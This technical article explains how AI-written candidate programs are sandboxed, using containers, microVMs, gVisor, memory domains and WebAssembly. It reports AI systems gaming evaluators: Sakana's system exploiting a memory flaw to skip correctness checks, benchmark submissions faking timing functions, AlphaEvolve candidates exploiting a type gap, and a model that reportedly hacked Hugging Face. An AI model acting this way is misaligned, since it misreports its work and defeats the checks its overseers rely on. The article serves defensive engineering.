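# Sandboxing untrusted AI-generated programs with memory domains and capabilities, and why isolation is hard to make complete

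## What it means to contain a candidate program

Sandboxing is the practice of running a program inside an environment that limits what it can read, change or use. Web browsers sandbox the code that arrives with each page, and cloud companies sandbox software from customers they know nothing about. AI has increased the need for sandboxing because language models now write large numbers of programs, each of which has to be run before anyone knows whether it is safe or correct. Until that is known, the program is a candidate program. There is usually a proven program nearby, often on the same machine. People rely on the proven program because of a proof, tests or long use, and the candidate must not be able to alter it. In *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, Willison (2026) ranked running untrusted code safely among the most important problems to solve in 2026.

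### An evaluator and its candidate

Suppose a company has a correct but slow routine for multiplying matrices on a graphics processor (GPU), and an AI proposes a faster one. An evaluator, itself an ordinary program, runs both routines on the same random inputs and compares their outputs, using the old routine's output as the reference answer. If the outputs agree to within a small tolerance, the evaluator times the new routine. The evaluator and the old routine are the proven programs, and the new routine is the candidate.

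The comparison is valid only if the candidate computed its own output and the evaluator has not been modified. Shared memory undermines both conditions. Loading the candidate directly into the running evaluator is convenient, but it may let the candidate's instructions reach the reference answer, the clock functions and the comparison code.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, ran into this in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) presented a system in which language models write GPU routines in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. (These routines are called "kernels", but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) The system loaded each new routine into PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, checked its output against PyTorch's, and used the fastest routines to generate further versions. Sakana reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186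 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those.

Then an outside user tested the routines and found that the system had cheated. According to Sakana, it had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's public statement, which has "a number of cases" instead. Neither version includes a count. Sakana then strengthened the evaluation code. The exploit required no human attacker, because an evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, and a routine that skips the work but still passes the check scores very well.

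*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault. The evaluator runs the reference routine and releases the memory that held the answer. The GPU's memory manager then gives that memory, uncleared, to the candidate. If the candidate leaves part of its output area unwritten, that part may already hold the correct numbers, and the candidate can pass the comparison without computing them. Tam and colleagues prevent this by keeping the reference answer in memory until the comparison is over, so that the candidate never receives that piece of memory.

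Containment prevents only some kinds of cheating. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written GPU routines, checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 replaced the evaluator's timing functions with ones that reported false times, which isolating the candidate from the evaluator would have prevented. The largest group, 259 submissions, calculated at a lower numerical precision than the task required. Isolation can't prevent this, because a candidate can reduce precision without accessing anything outside its own domain.

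A sandbox can protect the evaluator from the candidate, but it can't fix a weak test. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), also shows this problem. Its system's average speedup on 200 of the tasks fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded.

### Where candidate programs come from

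The evaluator in the example belongs to a method called program search. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose programs and an evaluator selects which to keep. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes that evaluator as a fixed piece of code that takes a program from the population, runs it and gives it a numerical score. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) calls the system a core component of the company's infrastructure and reports that one of its circuit designs went into the next generation of Google's AI chips. All Google Cloud customers have had access to AlphaEvolve since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Other people therefore come to rely on successful candidates, including any that the evaluator scored wrongly.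 *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's candidates do sometimes get a falsely high score, by returning a type of data that the evaluation function was not written to handle.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the candidate is the next version of the AI agent itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), consider such proofs impossible in practice and use tests instead. Over 80 rounds, their agent rewrote its own tools and raised its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, from 20% to 50%. Replacing proofs with tests matters for containment because every new version has to run before anyone can tell what it does. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in sandboxes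 with strict time limits and limited network access. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers successors such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

Coding agents produce candidate programs on a smaller scale, but often on a programmer's own laptop, where the programmer's passwords are also stored. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, OpenAI's Codex CLI by default let an agent write only to the working folder and blocked network access, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI offered a sandbox but left it off by default.

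The largest numbers of candidate programs come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts programming tasks, tests score the results, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform at the Chinese company DeepSeek on which a single unit of about 160 machines serves some 3 million sandboxes a day and has run more than 380,000 at once. The paper treats whatever an agent executes as untrustworthy, since it may corrupt files, exhaust resources or interfere with system components.

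*Sandman* (2026) describes another production training service, which usefully separates the agent's sandbox from the one where its code is tested. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its code changes and applies them in a fresh sandbox for testing. Anything else the agent did to its first sandbox stays behind. Evaluations of finished models need the same care. One led OpenAI to disclose in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the AI repository Hugging Face, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

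### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

"Safe" covers several aims here. UT Austin's *OS isolation*, a set of teaching slides, distinguishes them with the example of a teacher who grades homework by running each student's program under the teacher's own account. A hostile program could rewrite the tests so that they all pass, which violates integrity, the aim that the candidate cannot alter the proven program. It could read the teacher's login keys and send them to a stranger, which violates confidentiality, the aim that the candidate cannot read the proven program's secrets. Or it could start copies of itself until the other grading jobs get no processor time, which violates availability, the aim that the candidate cannot starve the programs around it.

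One measure rarely serves all of these. A time limit protects only availability. A read-only copy of the tests preserves their integrity, but the candidate can still read them. Cutting the network stops the program from sending a key anywhere, but not from reading it.

A sandbox can protect the integrity of the proven program's data while failing to keep that data confidential. To alter the proven program, a candidate has to write to a particular place in memory or in a file, and the processor and the operating system can check each write and refuse it. A candidate can learn data without any such write, by observing effects such as how long its own operations take. A measurable effect that reveals another program's data is called a side channel. Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi (2019), who worked on the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, found in *Spectre is here to stay* that untrusted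 code could use side channels to read all the memory in its address space, whatever the rules of the programming language.

That makes integrity easier to achieve than confidentiality, but integrity still depends partly on confidentiality. A candidate that steals a password may later use it to make any change the password authorizes. The leftover reference answer that Tam and colleagues describe also involves problems of both kinds. Nothing altered the evaluator, but the verdict was wrong because the candidate's output contained an answer that should have been inaccessible to it.

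Availability is usually the easiest to restore, since the operator can stop the candidate. But the candidate can start other programs that outlive it, so the supervisor has to stop the whole group.

### Address spaces, page tables and system calls

Physical memory is a long row of numbered cells. If programs used those numbers directly, any program could overwrite any other. Modern processors prevent this by giving each running program (a process) its own address space, which Stevens Institute of Technology's *OS Concepts and Structure* defines as the range of memory addresses valid for that process.

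Each time a process uses an address, the processor translates it into a physical address using a page table. The table maps blocks of addresses, typically four kilobytes each, to physical memory and records whether the process may read each block, write to it or execute it as code. Two processes can both use address 5,000 and reach different physical memory. If the candidate's table has no entry for the evaluator's memory, the candidate has no address that leads there. If it tries to use an address without an entry, or to write to a read-only block, the processor halts the instruction and passes control to the operating system.

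These protections would not work if the candidate could edit its own page table. Processors therefore have two modes, privileged and user. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia describe the difference as a single extra bit that records which mode is on. Certain instructions work only in privileged mode, including those that communicate with devices or select a page table. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in privileged mode, and everything else runs in user mode.

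A program that could never leave user mode would be safe but nearly useless, since it could not open a file. To do such things, it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The instruction that makes the call switches the processor to privileged mode and at the same time jumps to a location that the kernel fixed in advance. Arpaci-Dusseau, in *Mechanism*, explains that the operating system tells the hardware where to find the table of these locations. The program can choose what to request, but not where in the kernel execution begins. Slides from the University of Washington describe the result as a limited number of very carefully coded entry points.

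Applied to the GPU example, this suggests an obvious repair. Put the candidate in a process of its own, pass the inputs in and the outputs back, and the evaluator's timing functions are out of reach. (The GPU has memory of its own, which needs the same separation.)

How good the repair is depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. "Trusted" means only that the isolation depends on a component, which may still be full of mistakes. For two processes on one machine, the base contains the processor and the entire kernel, including device drivers. One exploitable fault in any of these can undo the separation, however carefully the evaluator was written. A smaller base is easier to review and test, and if it is small enough, it may be possible to prove it correct. When the evaluator and candidate share a process,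 the base includes the candidate, so there is no isolation.

### Why the container is the baseline

Separate processes have separate memory, but by default they still see the same files and network, and each other. On Linux, a container combines several kernel features to restrict what processes can see and do. Namespaces give the container's processes their own lists of files, processes and network connections. Control groups cap their memory, processor time and number of processes. A filter blocks some system calls.

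Many people begin with containers because they start quickly and take up little room. One DeepSeek machine can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs (virtual machines with few virtual devices). Huang and colleagues use containers as their main sandbox for software-engineering tasks.

The weakness of containers is that all those on a machine make their system calls to the host's kernel. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them, according to shayon.dev's guide. The default filter in Docker, the most familiar container software, blocks 40 to 50 of them. The other 300 or so run kernel code that the host and every other container also depend on. A kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts it. Huang and colleagues name the shared kernel as the main limitation of containers for security-sensitive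 work.

The trusted computing base includes the software that sets up the container and the container's settings, as well as the kernel. In January 2024 a flaw came to light in runc, the standard program for starting containers. It failed to close an internal reference to the host's files before handing over control, so programs inside the container could reach the host's file system even though their restricted view was intact. Three more flaws in runc followed in 2025 and allowed writing to protected places on the host. Even without such flaws, a container gives no protection if the operator attaches the host's whole disk to it. For this reason, UT Austin's slides attribute security to the list of what the operator delegates rather than to the word "container".

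Containers are still useful. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that many of the coding-agent sandboxes on the market rely on a shared kernel and that containers are weaker than microVMs. It does not extend that ranking to Seatbelt, the policy system built into Apple's macOS, because the answer depends on the threat. A shared kernel with sensible rules may be enough against a careless agent that might delete the wrong folder. It is harder to contain a candidate that has no intent but comes from a search that tries thousands of variants and keeps the ones that score well. Sakana's system worked this way, and it found a hole that its builders had missed.

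gVisor, an intermediate design from Google, improves isolation by placing a second kernel between the candidate program and the host. This kernel handles around 200 system calls itself and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the host kernel, but programs run somewhat slower. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) finds that timing can still leak through files that such sandboxes share.

### Five views and three questions

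Engineers who find the container too thin disagree about what should replace it or stand behind it. Five views have serious support:

- Give each candidate its own virtual machine with its own kernel, and let a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several, keep the machines apart.
- Leave candidate and proven program in one process, but divide its memory into domains whose access rules depend on which code is running.
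- Hand the candidate capabilities, unforgeable references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it, and give it no other rights.
- Run the candidate on an emulator, a program that carries out another machine's instructions in software, and keep the emulator small enough for a mathematical proof of its correctness.
- Assume that any boundary will fail one day, and arrange things so that a breach gains little and somebody notices it.

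They differ on three questions. The first is whether the layer beneath the sandbox is secure. Each design has a trusted computing base, which can be made smaller but not eliminated. The second is whether authority leaks through the things that the candidate may legitimately use. The AlphaEvolve programs that returned an unexpected type of data used the one path that the evaluator had to leave open, so they did not need to break through any isolation boundary. The third is whether isolation that engineers have shown in an emulator also holds in production, where the processor, devices and settings may differ from the ones they tested.

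## The case for giving each program its own virtual machine

All containers on a machine share one kernel, so operators who run untrusted code in containers try to limit which system calls, or requests to the kernel, that code can make. Each call they block makes the kernel a little safer but may break some programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains why Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped using containers as a boundary inside Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224.

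A virtual machine avoids that choice. The candidate gets its own guest kernel and can use all of it, because the isolation does not depend on that kernel. If the candidate exploits a bug in the guest kernel, it gains control of a machine that contains nothing else. To alter the evaluator, which runs outside, it would also have to get through the hypervisor, which exposes only memory, processor time and a few simple devices.

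The hypervisor may itself depend on the host's kernel, as Amazon's does. Agache and colleagues respond to this concern by citing other researchers' finding that only 3% of Linux kernel bugs lie in frequently used code. They say a hypervisor mostly uses that same code, but this is their impression from building one, not a measurement.

Virtual machines also suit programs that nobody has seen in advance. Lambda's customers can upload any Linux program, which ruled out sandboxes tied to one programming language. *Sandboxing AI agents*, an engineering post from the software company Cortex, argues that coding agents have far too many possible commands for anyone to list the safe ones. Cortex therefore gives each agent a disposable virtual machine in which it can run any command, including one that deletes every file.

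### The theorem of 1974

In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out three conditions that a hypervisor must satisfy:

- **Equivalence:** a program has the same effect under the hypervisor as on the bare machine, apart from differences in timing and in the amount of memory available.
- **Resource control:** a program cannot reach any resource that the hypervisor has not allotted to it, and the hypervisor can take back what it has allotted.
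- **Efficiency:** the processor executes all harmless instructions directly, without the hypervisor stepping in. (This excludes emulators.)

The resource control condition keeps a candidate contained. The other two conditions make that containment usable by letting an unmodified operating system run at close to full speed.

Their theorem gives a simple test, based on two properties of instructions, for whether a processor can support all three. An instruction is sensitive if it changes the processor's mode or the memory available to a program, or if its results depend on the mode or on the program's place in physical memory. An instruction is privileged if it works in privileged mode but causes a trap in user mode, meaning the processor halts it and passes control to the system software. Under the theorem, a hypervisor is possible if every sensitive instruction is also privileged.

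The proof describes the state of a computer as S = (E, M, P, R). E is the contents of memory, M the mode, P the address of the next instruction, and R a register that records where the program's memory begins and how large it is. A function f maps each state of the bare machine to the corresponding state of a machine with a hypervisor installed. Equivalence then means that for every sequence of instructions e there is a sequence e′ such that

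f(e(S)) = e′(f(S)).

Running a program on the bare machine and then converting the final state to its virtual machine equivalent gives the same result as converting the initial state and then running the program under the hypervisor. Harmless instructions meet this condition without the hypervisor's help because they behave identically in both places. A sensitive instruction meets it if it traps, since the hypervisor can then apply the instruction's effect to the virtual machine's own state. If each instruction meets the condition, so does any finite sequence of them.

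The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a hypervisor can sometimes work around an instruction that fails it. The theorem shows how to contain a program that only computes. Its model leaves out devices and interrupts, so containing a program that reads a disk requires additional mechanisms.

### Seventeen instructions on the Pentium

Processor designers took a long time to apply this result. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a Cooperative Computing Lab post about a graduate class, calls it the most important persistently ignored result in computer science. The x86 processors in most personal computers are the best-known example of a design that ignored it. Robin and Irvine (2000), in *Analysis of the Intel Pentium's Ability to Support a Secure Virtual Machine*, checked all of the Pentium's roughly 250 instructions and found 17 that were sensitive but not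 privileged.

One of them, POPF, loads a set of control flags, including the flag that turns interrupts on and off. An operating system may turn interrupts off while it updates an important list. When a guest kernel tries to do this with POPF, it lacks the necessary privilege, so the processor leaves the flag unchanged and raises no trap. The guest kernel continues as if interrupts were off, and the hypervisor cannot correct the mistake. Another instruction, SGDT, returns the address of the processor's table of memory segments. A guest that uses it gets the address of the host's table instead of its own.

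Hypervisors could still run on such processors by inspecting the guest's code before it executed and forcing a trap at each troublesome instruction, but this added more software to the trusted computing base. Robin and Irvine describe a cleaner solution from an earlier project, in which the designers of a secure hypervisor for the VAX computer changed the processor's internal code to fix four faulty instructions.

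Intel and AMD eventually changed their hardware too, adding a guest mode in which the guest kernel has its own privileged and user levels. *System Virtual Machines* (Uhlig, 2005) is a tutorial on virtualizing processors that uses Intel's version, called VT, as its case study. In guest mode, POPF can change the guest's interrupt flag without affecting the host's. The hypervisor also gives the processor a list of events that must trigger a virtual machine exit, which stops the guest and returns control to the host.

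### One memory access through two sets of tables

In a virtual machine, a memory address takes three forms. The candidate uses a guest virtual address, which the guest kernel's page tables convert to a guest physical address. The guest kernel treats this as a real location, but a second set of page tables, controlled by the hypervisor, converts it to a host physical address, which identifies an actual memory cell.

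Suppose a candidate reads address 5,000, and memory is divided into pages of 4,096 bytes, numbered from zero. The address is 904 bytes into page 1. If the guest's tables map page 1 to guest physical page 70, the guest physical address is 70 × 4,096 + 904 = 287,624. If the hypervisor's tables map guest physical page 70 to host page 9,312, the data is at host physical address 9,312 × 4,096 + 904 = 38,142,856.

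The second conversion provides the isolation. A candidate that has taken over the guest kernel can write anything into the guest's page tables, but the processor treats every address there as a guest physical address and uses the hypervisor's tables to convert it. If those tables have no entry for the evaluator's memory, no guest address can reach it. An attempt to use a page without an entry causes an exit.

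The drawback is that the processor has more tables to search. Page tables on 64-bit x86 processors usually form a tree with four levels. On a bare machine, the processor finds a physical address by reading one entry at each level, which takes four memory references. In a virtual machine, the guest's tables are themselves at guest physical addresses, so the processor has to locate each table before it can read it:

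1. The processor starts with the guest physical address of the guest's top table. It reads four entries in the hypervisor's tables to find that table in real memory, then reads the guest's entry. This takes five references.
2. The entry contains the guest physical address of the next table down. The processor repeats the five references for each of the three remaining levels, bringing the total to 20.
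3. The last guest entry gives the guest physical address of the data. The processor reads four more entries in the hypervisor's tables to convert it, bringing the total to 24.

The processor can read the data only after it has translated the address. With g levels of guest tables and h levels of hypervisor tables, translation requires g(h + 1) + h memory references, so four levels of each require 4 × 5 + 4 = 24.

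Most accesses avoid this search because the processor keeps recent conversions in a small cache. Programs that jump around a large area of memory slow down the most, because the cache often lacks the conversion they need. Using two-megabyte pages in both sets of tables shortens the search to three levels per tree, which lowers the worst case to 15 references.

Before processors could search two sets of tables, hypervisors used page-table shadowing, which Uhlig's tutorial also covers. The hypervisor maintained a single table that mapped guest virtual addresses directly to host physical addresses. A search took only four memory references, but the hypervisor had to track every change the guest made to its own tables. Two-stage translation makes some searches longer in return for fewer exits and a simpler hypervisor.

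### One exit for a device request

Cortex's post includes a guest small enough to follow completely. It adds 2 and 2 and stops. The host can learn the answer only by reading a register of the halted virtual processor, because the guest has no screen, disk or network. A slightly longer version then writes the character "4" to a numbered port, as a program would to send text to a serial console:

1. The guest executes the instruction that writes to the port. That instruction is on the list of events that cause an exit, so the processor saves the guest's state and returns to the host's kernel.
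2. KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, records the reason for the exit, the port number and the character. It then returns control to the ordinary process that started the guest.
3. That process reads the record and decides what the request means. In Cortex's example, it prints the character.
4. The process calls KVM again, and the guest continues with its next instruction.

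The guest never has access to the host's screen. It can only supply a number and a character, and the software outside the virtual machine determines what happens to them.

A disk request follows the same route with more data. The guest describes the request in memory that the hypervisor can also read, listing the disk blocks it needs and where in guest memory to put them. It then writes to a notification address, which causes the exit. The hypervisor checks the description, copies the blocks from a file on the host and sends the guest a virtual interrupt. A single notification can cover many requests, which saves time because an exit takes far longer than an ordinary instruction. However, the description comes entirely from the untrusted guest, so a bug in the code that reads it can let the guest escape the virtual machine.

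### Firecracker and its outer jail

One way to reduce such mistakes is to use less of that code. QEMU, the software most often paired with KVM, emulates more than 40 devices and has more than 1.4 million lines of code. AWS kept KVM but wrote Firecracker, a much smaller program that runs microVMs, to use instead of QEMU. Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that customers wanted faster scaling and shorter delays than traditional virtual machines could provide.

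Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. Its builders wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The trusted computing base also includes KVM, which adds another 120,000 lines, and the host's Linux kernel, on which both depend. Agache and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose Linux's existing components because these were well proven and familiar to AWS's operators.

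In 2020 Firecracker offered a guest only a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller. The disk code had around 1,400 lines, the console 250 and the keyboard controller fewer than 50. The disk presents plain numbered blocks, and the guest kernel organizes them into files. Sharing a folder from the host would have been more convenient but would have exposed the host's large and complex file-system code to the guest. As of January 2026, the project's description also listed optional devices for direct connections between host and guest, random numbers and persistent memory, and a way to add memory while the guest is running.

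Firecracker also has an outer jail in case a guest takes over the Firecracker process. Each microVM has its own process, and before the guest starts, a program called the jailer gives that process a restricted view of files, other processes and the network. The jailer also removes the process's privileges and limits it to 24 system calls, with further checks on their arguments. Containers use the same techniques, but the techniques work better here because the program inside the jail is known in advance and needs very few calls, while a container has to accommodate whatever the candidate does.

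AWS designed Firecracker to start a guest's first program in under 125 milliseconds and to create up to 150 microVMs a second on one host. Cortex still gives a start time of about 125 milliseconds. Starting that quickly requires a stripped-down guest kernel, because Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds in tests. Firecracker used about 3 megabytes of memory per microVM beyond the guest's allotment, compared with 13 for Cloud Hypervisor, a related program, and 131 for QEMU. The smallest Lambda functions have 128 megabytes, so QEMU's overhead would have more than doubled their memory use. The overhead figures exclude the guest kernel, which uses memory from the guest's allotment.

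By 2020 Lambda was using Firecracker to handle trillions of requests a month for hundreds of thousands of customers. This is good evidence that giving each program a virtual machine is practical at scale. It is weaker evidence about security, because we can't tell from the number of requests how many came from capable attackers.

### gVisor's kernel in an ordinary process

The second kernel in gVisor is an ordinary program written in Go. According to shayon.dev's guide, gVisor intercepts each system call the candidate makes and passes it to a process called the Sentry, which handles it using its own code and data. If the candidate needs a file, the Sentry sends the request to another process, the Gofer, which handles files.

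An attacker would have to find a bug in the Sentry and then escape from it using the few host system calls the Sentry can make. A bug in the Linux kernel's version of a system call does not expose the host if the Sentry handles that call itself.

Firecracker imitates a simple machine and runs a real Linux kernel on it, so almost any Linux program works. gVisor imitates Linux itself, a much larger interface, and programs that need a missing feature will fail. gVisor can run without hardware virtualization, so it is useful on rented cloud machines that don't offer it. But its final barrier is the host kernel's separation of processes, whereas Firecracker's guests also have to get past the second set of page tables.

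According to the guide, microVMs provide stronger isolation than gVisor, but either is defensible for AI-generated code. gVisor's interception slows programs that read and write a lot, though short scripts and tests usually run well. The guide also warns that candidates in the same gVisor sandbox share one Sentry, so an operator who groups them needs additional barriers between them.

### AI services and coding agents in 2026

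Services that run AI agents' code in the cloud have largely adopted microVMs. *SideKernel*, a 2026 paper, lists E2B, Vercel Sandbox, Deno Sandbox and Fly.io's Sprites among the services that use them. Cortex runs its coding agents in Firecracker. A small program inside each guest receives commands from the host and sends back the output.

On programmers' own computers, the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build still rely on operating-system rules or language-based isolation. These are more convenient than a separate machine, and can be more convenient than having no sandbox. According to shayon.dev's guide, the coding tool Cursor interrupts its users about 40% less often when an agent can run freely within operating-system rules than when users must approve each command.

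Local microVMs are becoming more common. Docker released its version, Docker Sandboxes, in January 2026. Apple's Containerization framework, announced in 2025, gives each container on a Mac its own lightweight virtual machine.

SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for Macs, and its developer began by asking why so few people use sandboxes. Of 68 users of coding agents who answered a survey, 26 were using a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 21 had never considered it. The survey was informal and a third of respondents worked in security, so the share of all programmers who use sandboxes is probably lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most often about network connections, setting up their tools again, and sharing files with the host.

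The developer then compared SideKernel with four other local microVM sandboxes on 23 tests based on these complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. The tests checked whether a feature existed, not how securely it worked, and SideKernel's developer designed and ran them. Nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

### Speed, density and convenience

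A microVM does pure calculation almost as fast as the bare machine, but its input and output are much slower. In 2020 a Firecracker guest could make about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and its network connection carried about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve the disk figures but did not expect their design to match direct access to the hardware.

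Operators can hide most of the start time by keeping spare microVMs ready. They need as many spares as the rate of new requests multiplied by the time it takes to create a microVM, so at eight requests a second and 125 milliseconds per microVM, one spare is enough on average. They can also start a guest once, install its tools, save its complete state, and then restore copies from that state in milliseconds.

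Memory use is harder to reduce. DeepSeek's machines, for example, hold only a quarter as many microVMs as containers. Some security settings add further overhead. To reduce side channels, AWS turns off the processor feature that lets two programs share a core and does not let guests share identical pages of memory.

The matrix routine needs a GPU, but AWS states in its launch announcement that Firecracker supports no graphics or accelerators and cannot give a guest access to a physical device. Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU can give a guest direct use of a GPU, but the isolation then also depends on the GPU and its internal software.

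Convenient features can also weaken a virtual machine's isolation. Firecracker's builders rejected folder sharing for security reasons, but SideKernel makes the user's current folder available inside the guest because programmers expect a coding agent to work on their real files. When the agent opens a network port, SideKernel also connects that port to the user's Mac automatically. SideKernel's developer explicitly accepts the risk that a hostile agent could destroy anything in the shared folder, or offer a malicious service to the Mac through one of those ports, without escaping from the virtual machine.

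## The case for memory domains inside one process

A microVM adds little overhead to a candidate that runs for several minutes. It is a poor fit for a candidate that the proven program calls a million times a second, such as a comparison function inside a sorting routine or a user-defined data type inside a database. The program would then spend most of its time crossing the microVM boundary.

Memory domains suit programs like these. Because all the domains in a process share one address space, a call from one to another needs no system call and no new page tables. Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues (2018), in *ERIM*, compared the cost of such a call with the alternatives:

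| Operation | Processor cycles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary function call | 8 |
| Function call into another memory domain | 69 |
| Simplest system call | 152 |
| Call that switches the hypervisor's page tables | 332 |
| Switch between page tables managed by the kernel | 6,050 |

The test processor ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second, so a million domain calls a second would add 61 million cycles, or 2.3% of its time. A million of the switches in the last row would take more than twice the cycles available in a second. The low overhead of domain calls makes it practical to isolate a single library, or the few functions that handle an encryption key.

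### Masking addresses in software

The idea is older than the hardware that now supports it. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, kept a candidate inside its own part of an address space by changing its machine code. They gave the candidate one segment for its code and another for its data. A segment is a block of memory whose addresses all begin with the same bits, called the segment identifier. Before each instruction that might write outside the data segment, they inserted two instructions that force the address back into it:

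safe address = (address AND mask) OR segment identifier

The AND clears the leading bits of the address, and the OR replaces them with the candidate's own. Suppose addresses have 32 bits, written as eight hexadecimal digits of four bits each (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number). The first two digits identify the segment, and the candidate's data segment is 0x12. The candidate tries to write to 0x3400ABCD, where the evaluator keeps a test result:

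0x3400ABCD AND 0x00FFFFFF = 0x0000ABCD

0x0000ABCD OR 0x12000000 = 0x1200ABCD

The write lands in the candidate's own memory. An address already in the segment, such as 0x12005678, is unchanged, so a correct program behaves as before. The same method keeps jumps inside the code segment.

A candidate might jump directly to the write and skip the two instructions before it. To make this harmless, the write takes its address from a register that only the inserted code may change, so the register holds an address in the right segment wherever the candidate jumps. When the system loads the program, a verifier checks that every risky write and jump follows this rule, and rejects the program otherwise. A fault in the compiler that inserted the instructions therefore doesn't endanger the evaluator, and the verifier is small enough that proving it correct mathematically is realistic.

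Masking doesn't restrict system calls. The kernel treats the candidate and the evaluator as one process, so it would let the candidate close or delete files that the evaluator needs. Wahbe and colleagues sent the candidate's system calls through trusted code that checks whether each one is safe.

Confining writes and jumps slowed programs by an average of 4.3% on two kinds of workstation. Confining reads as well raised the slowdown to 21.8% on one and 17.6% on the other. Confining only writes and jumps protects integrity but not confidentiality. That would not be enough for the matrix evaluator, because a candidate that can read the reference answer can copy it.

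In return, crossing between domains took 1.1 microseconds on the slower machine, compared with 205 for a round trip between two processes through a pipe, a standard channel for passing data between them. Wahbe and colleagues give a formula for when the exchange is worthwhile:

savings = (1 − r)t<sub>c</sub> − ht<sub>d</sub>

Here t<sub>c</sub> is the share of time a program spends crossing hardware boundaries, t<sub>d</sub> is the share it spends in the candidate's code, h is the slowdown from masking, and r is the ratio of software to hardware crossing time. With the figures above, r is about 0.005 and h is 0.043. A program that spends 30% of its time on crossings and the rest in the candidate saves 0.995 × 0.30 − 0.043 × 0.70, or about 27% of its running time. If crossings take only 1% of the time, the program runs about 3% longer, and separate processes are the better choice.

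The database POSTGRES was a good test because users could add data types whose C code ran inside the database. On four queries that used such types, software isolation added between 1.7% and 5.7% overhead. Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have added between 19% and 39%.

### WebAssembly's linear memory

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that browsers and cloud services use to run programs they don't trust. Each program normally gets a single block of memory, called its linear memory, with addresses that start from zero. What the program treats as a pointer is only a position in that block. The compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code adds the real starting address, or base:

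real address = base + index + offset

The index and the offset are both unsigned 32-bit numbers, so their sum is less than 2³³, or 8 gigabytes. The runtime (the software that compiles and runs the program) reserves 8 gigabytes of addresses from the base onward. The first 4 gigabytes are for the linear memory, and the other 4 are a guard region with no physical memory behind it, where any access causes a trap.

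Suppose a candidate uses an index of 4,000,000,000 and an offset of 1,000,000,000. Their sum is 705,032,704 bytes past the end of the first 4 gigabytes, so the access falls in the guard region and the processor stops it. No choice of index and offset can produce an address below the base or beyond the guard region.

This arrangement avoids a separate check on every access. According to the tuning guide for Wasmtime, a runtime used mainly on servers, such checks make programs between 1.2 and 1.8 times slower. The arrangement also corrects a drawback of masking. Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Segue & ColorGuard* that a masked address wraps around and silently corrupts the candidate's own data, whereas WebAssembly requires a trap. With a trap, the evaluator learns that the candidate failed instead of receiving a plausible wrong answer.

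The method depends on 32-bit indices. A newer form of WebAssembly allows 64-bit indices, which can reach past any guard region that would fit in the address space. Döllerer and Engelke (2024), in *Performant Bounds Checking for 64-Bit WebAssembly*, found that software checks on these indices added more than 100% to running time. They reduced the overhead to 12.7% by using guard pages at two levels.

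WebAssembly restricts control flow and system access as well as memory. According to Wasmtime's *Security* page, a program can't reach the stack that holds its return addresses, and it can jump only to known destinations of the right type. It can't make system calls, and the only outside functions it can use are those the host has explicitly linked to it. When an instance finishes, Wasmtime also clears its memory where it can, as a precaution against leftover data like the reference answer that Tam and colleagues found in GPU memory.

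Wasmtime can create a sandbox in about 5 microseconds, compared with 125 milliseconds for a microVM, but the code inside runs more slowly. Narayan and colleagues put the usual overhead at 20% to 30% or more. They note that Firefox, which uses WebAssembly to contain third-party libraries, leaves out many media decoders because users would notice the delay. Their improvement, Segue, uses a leftover feature of x86 processors to add the sandbox's base address within the memory instruction. It cut WebAssembly's overhead by 44.7% on a set of standard benchmarks and by 75% for font rendering in Firefox.

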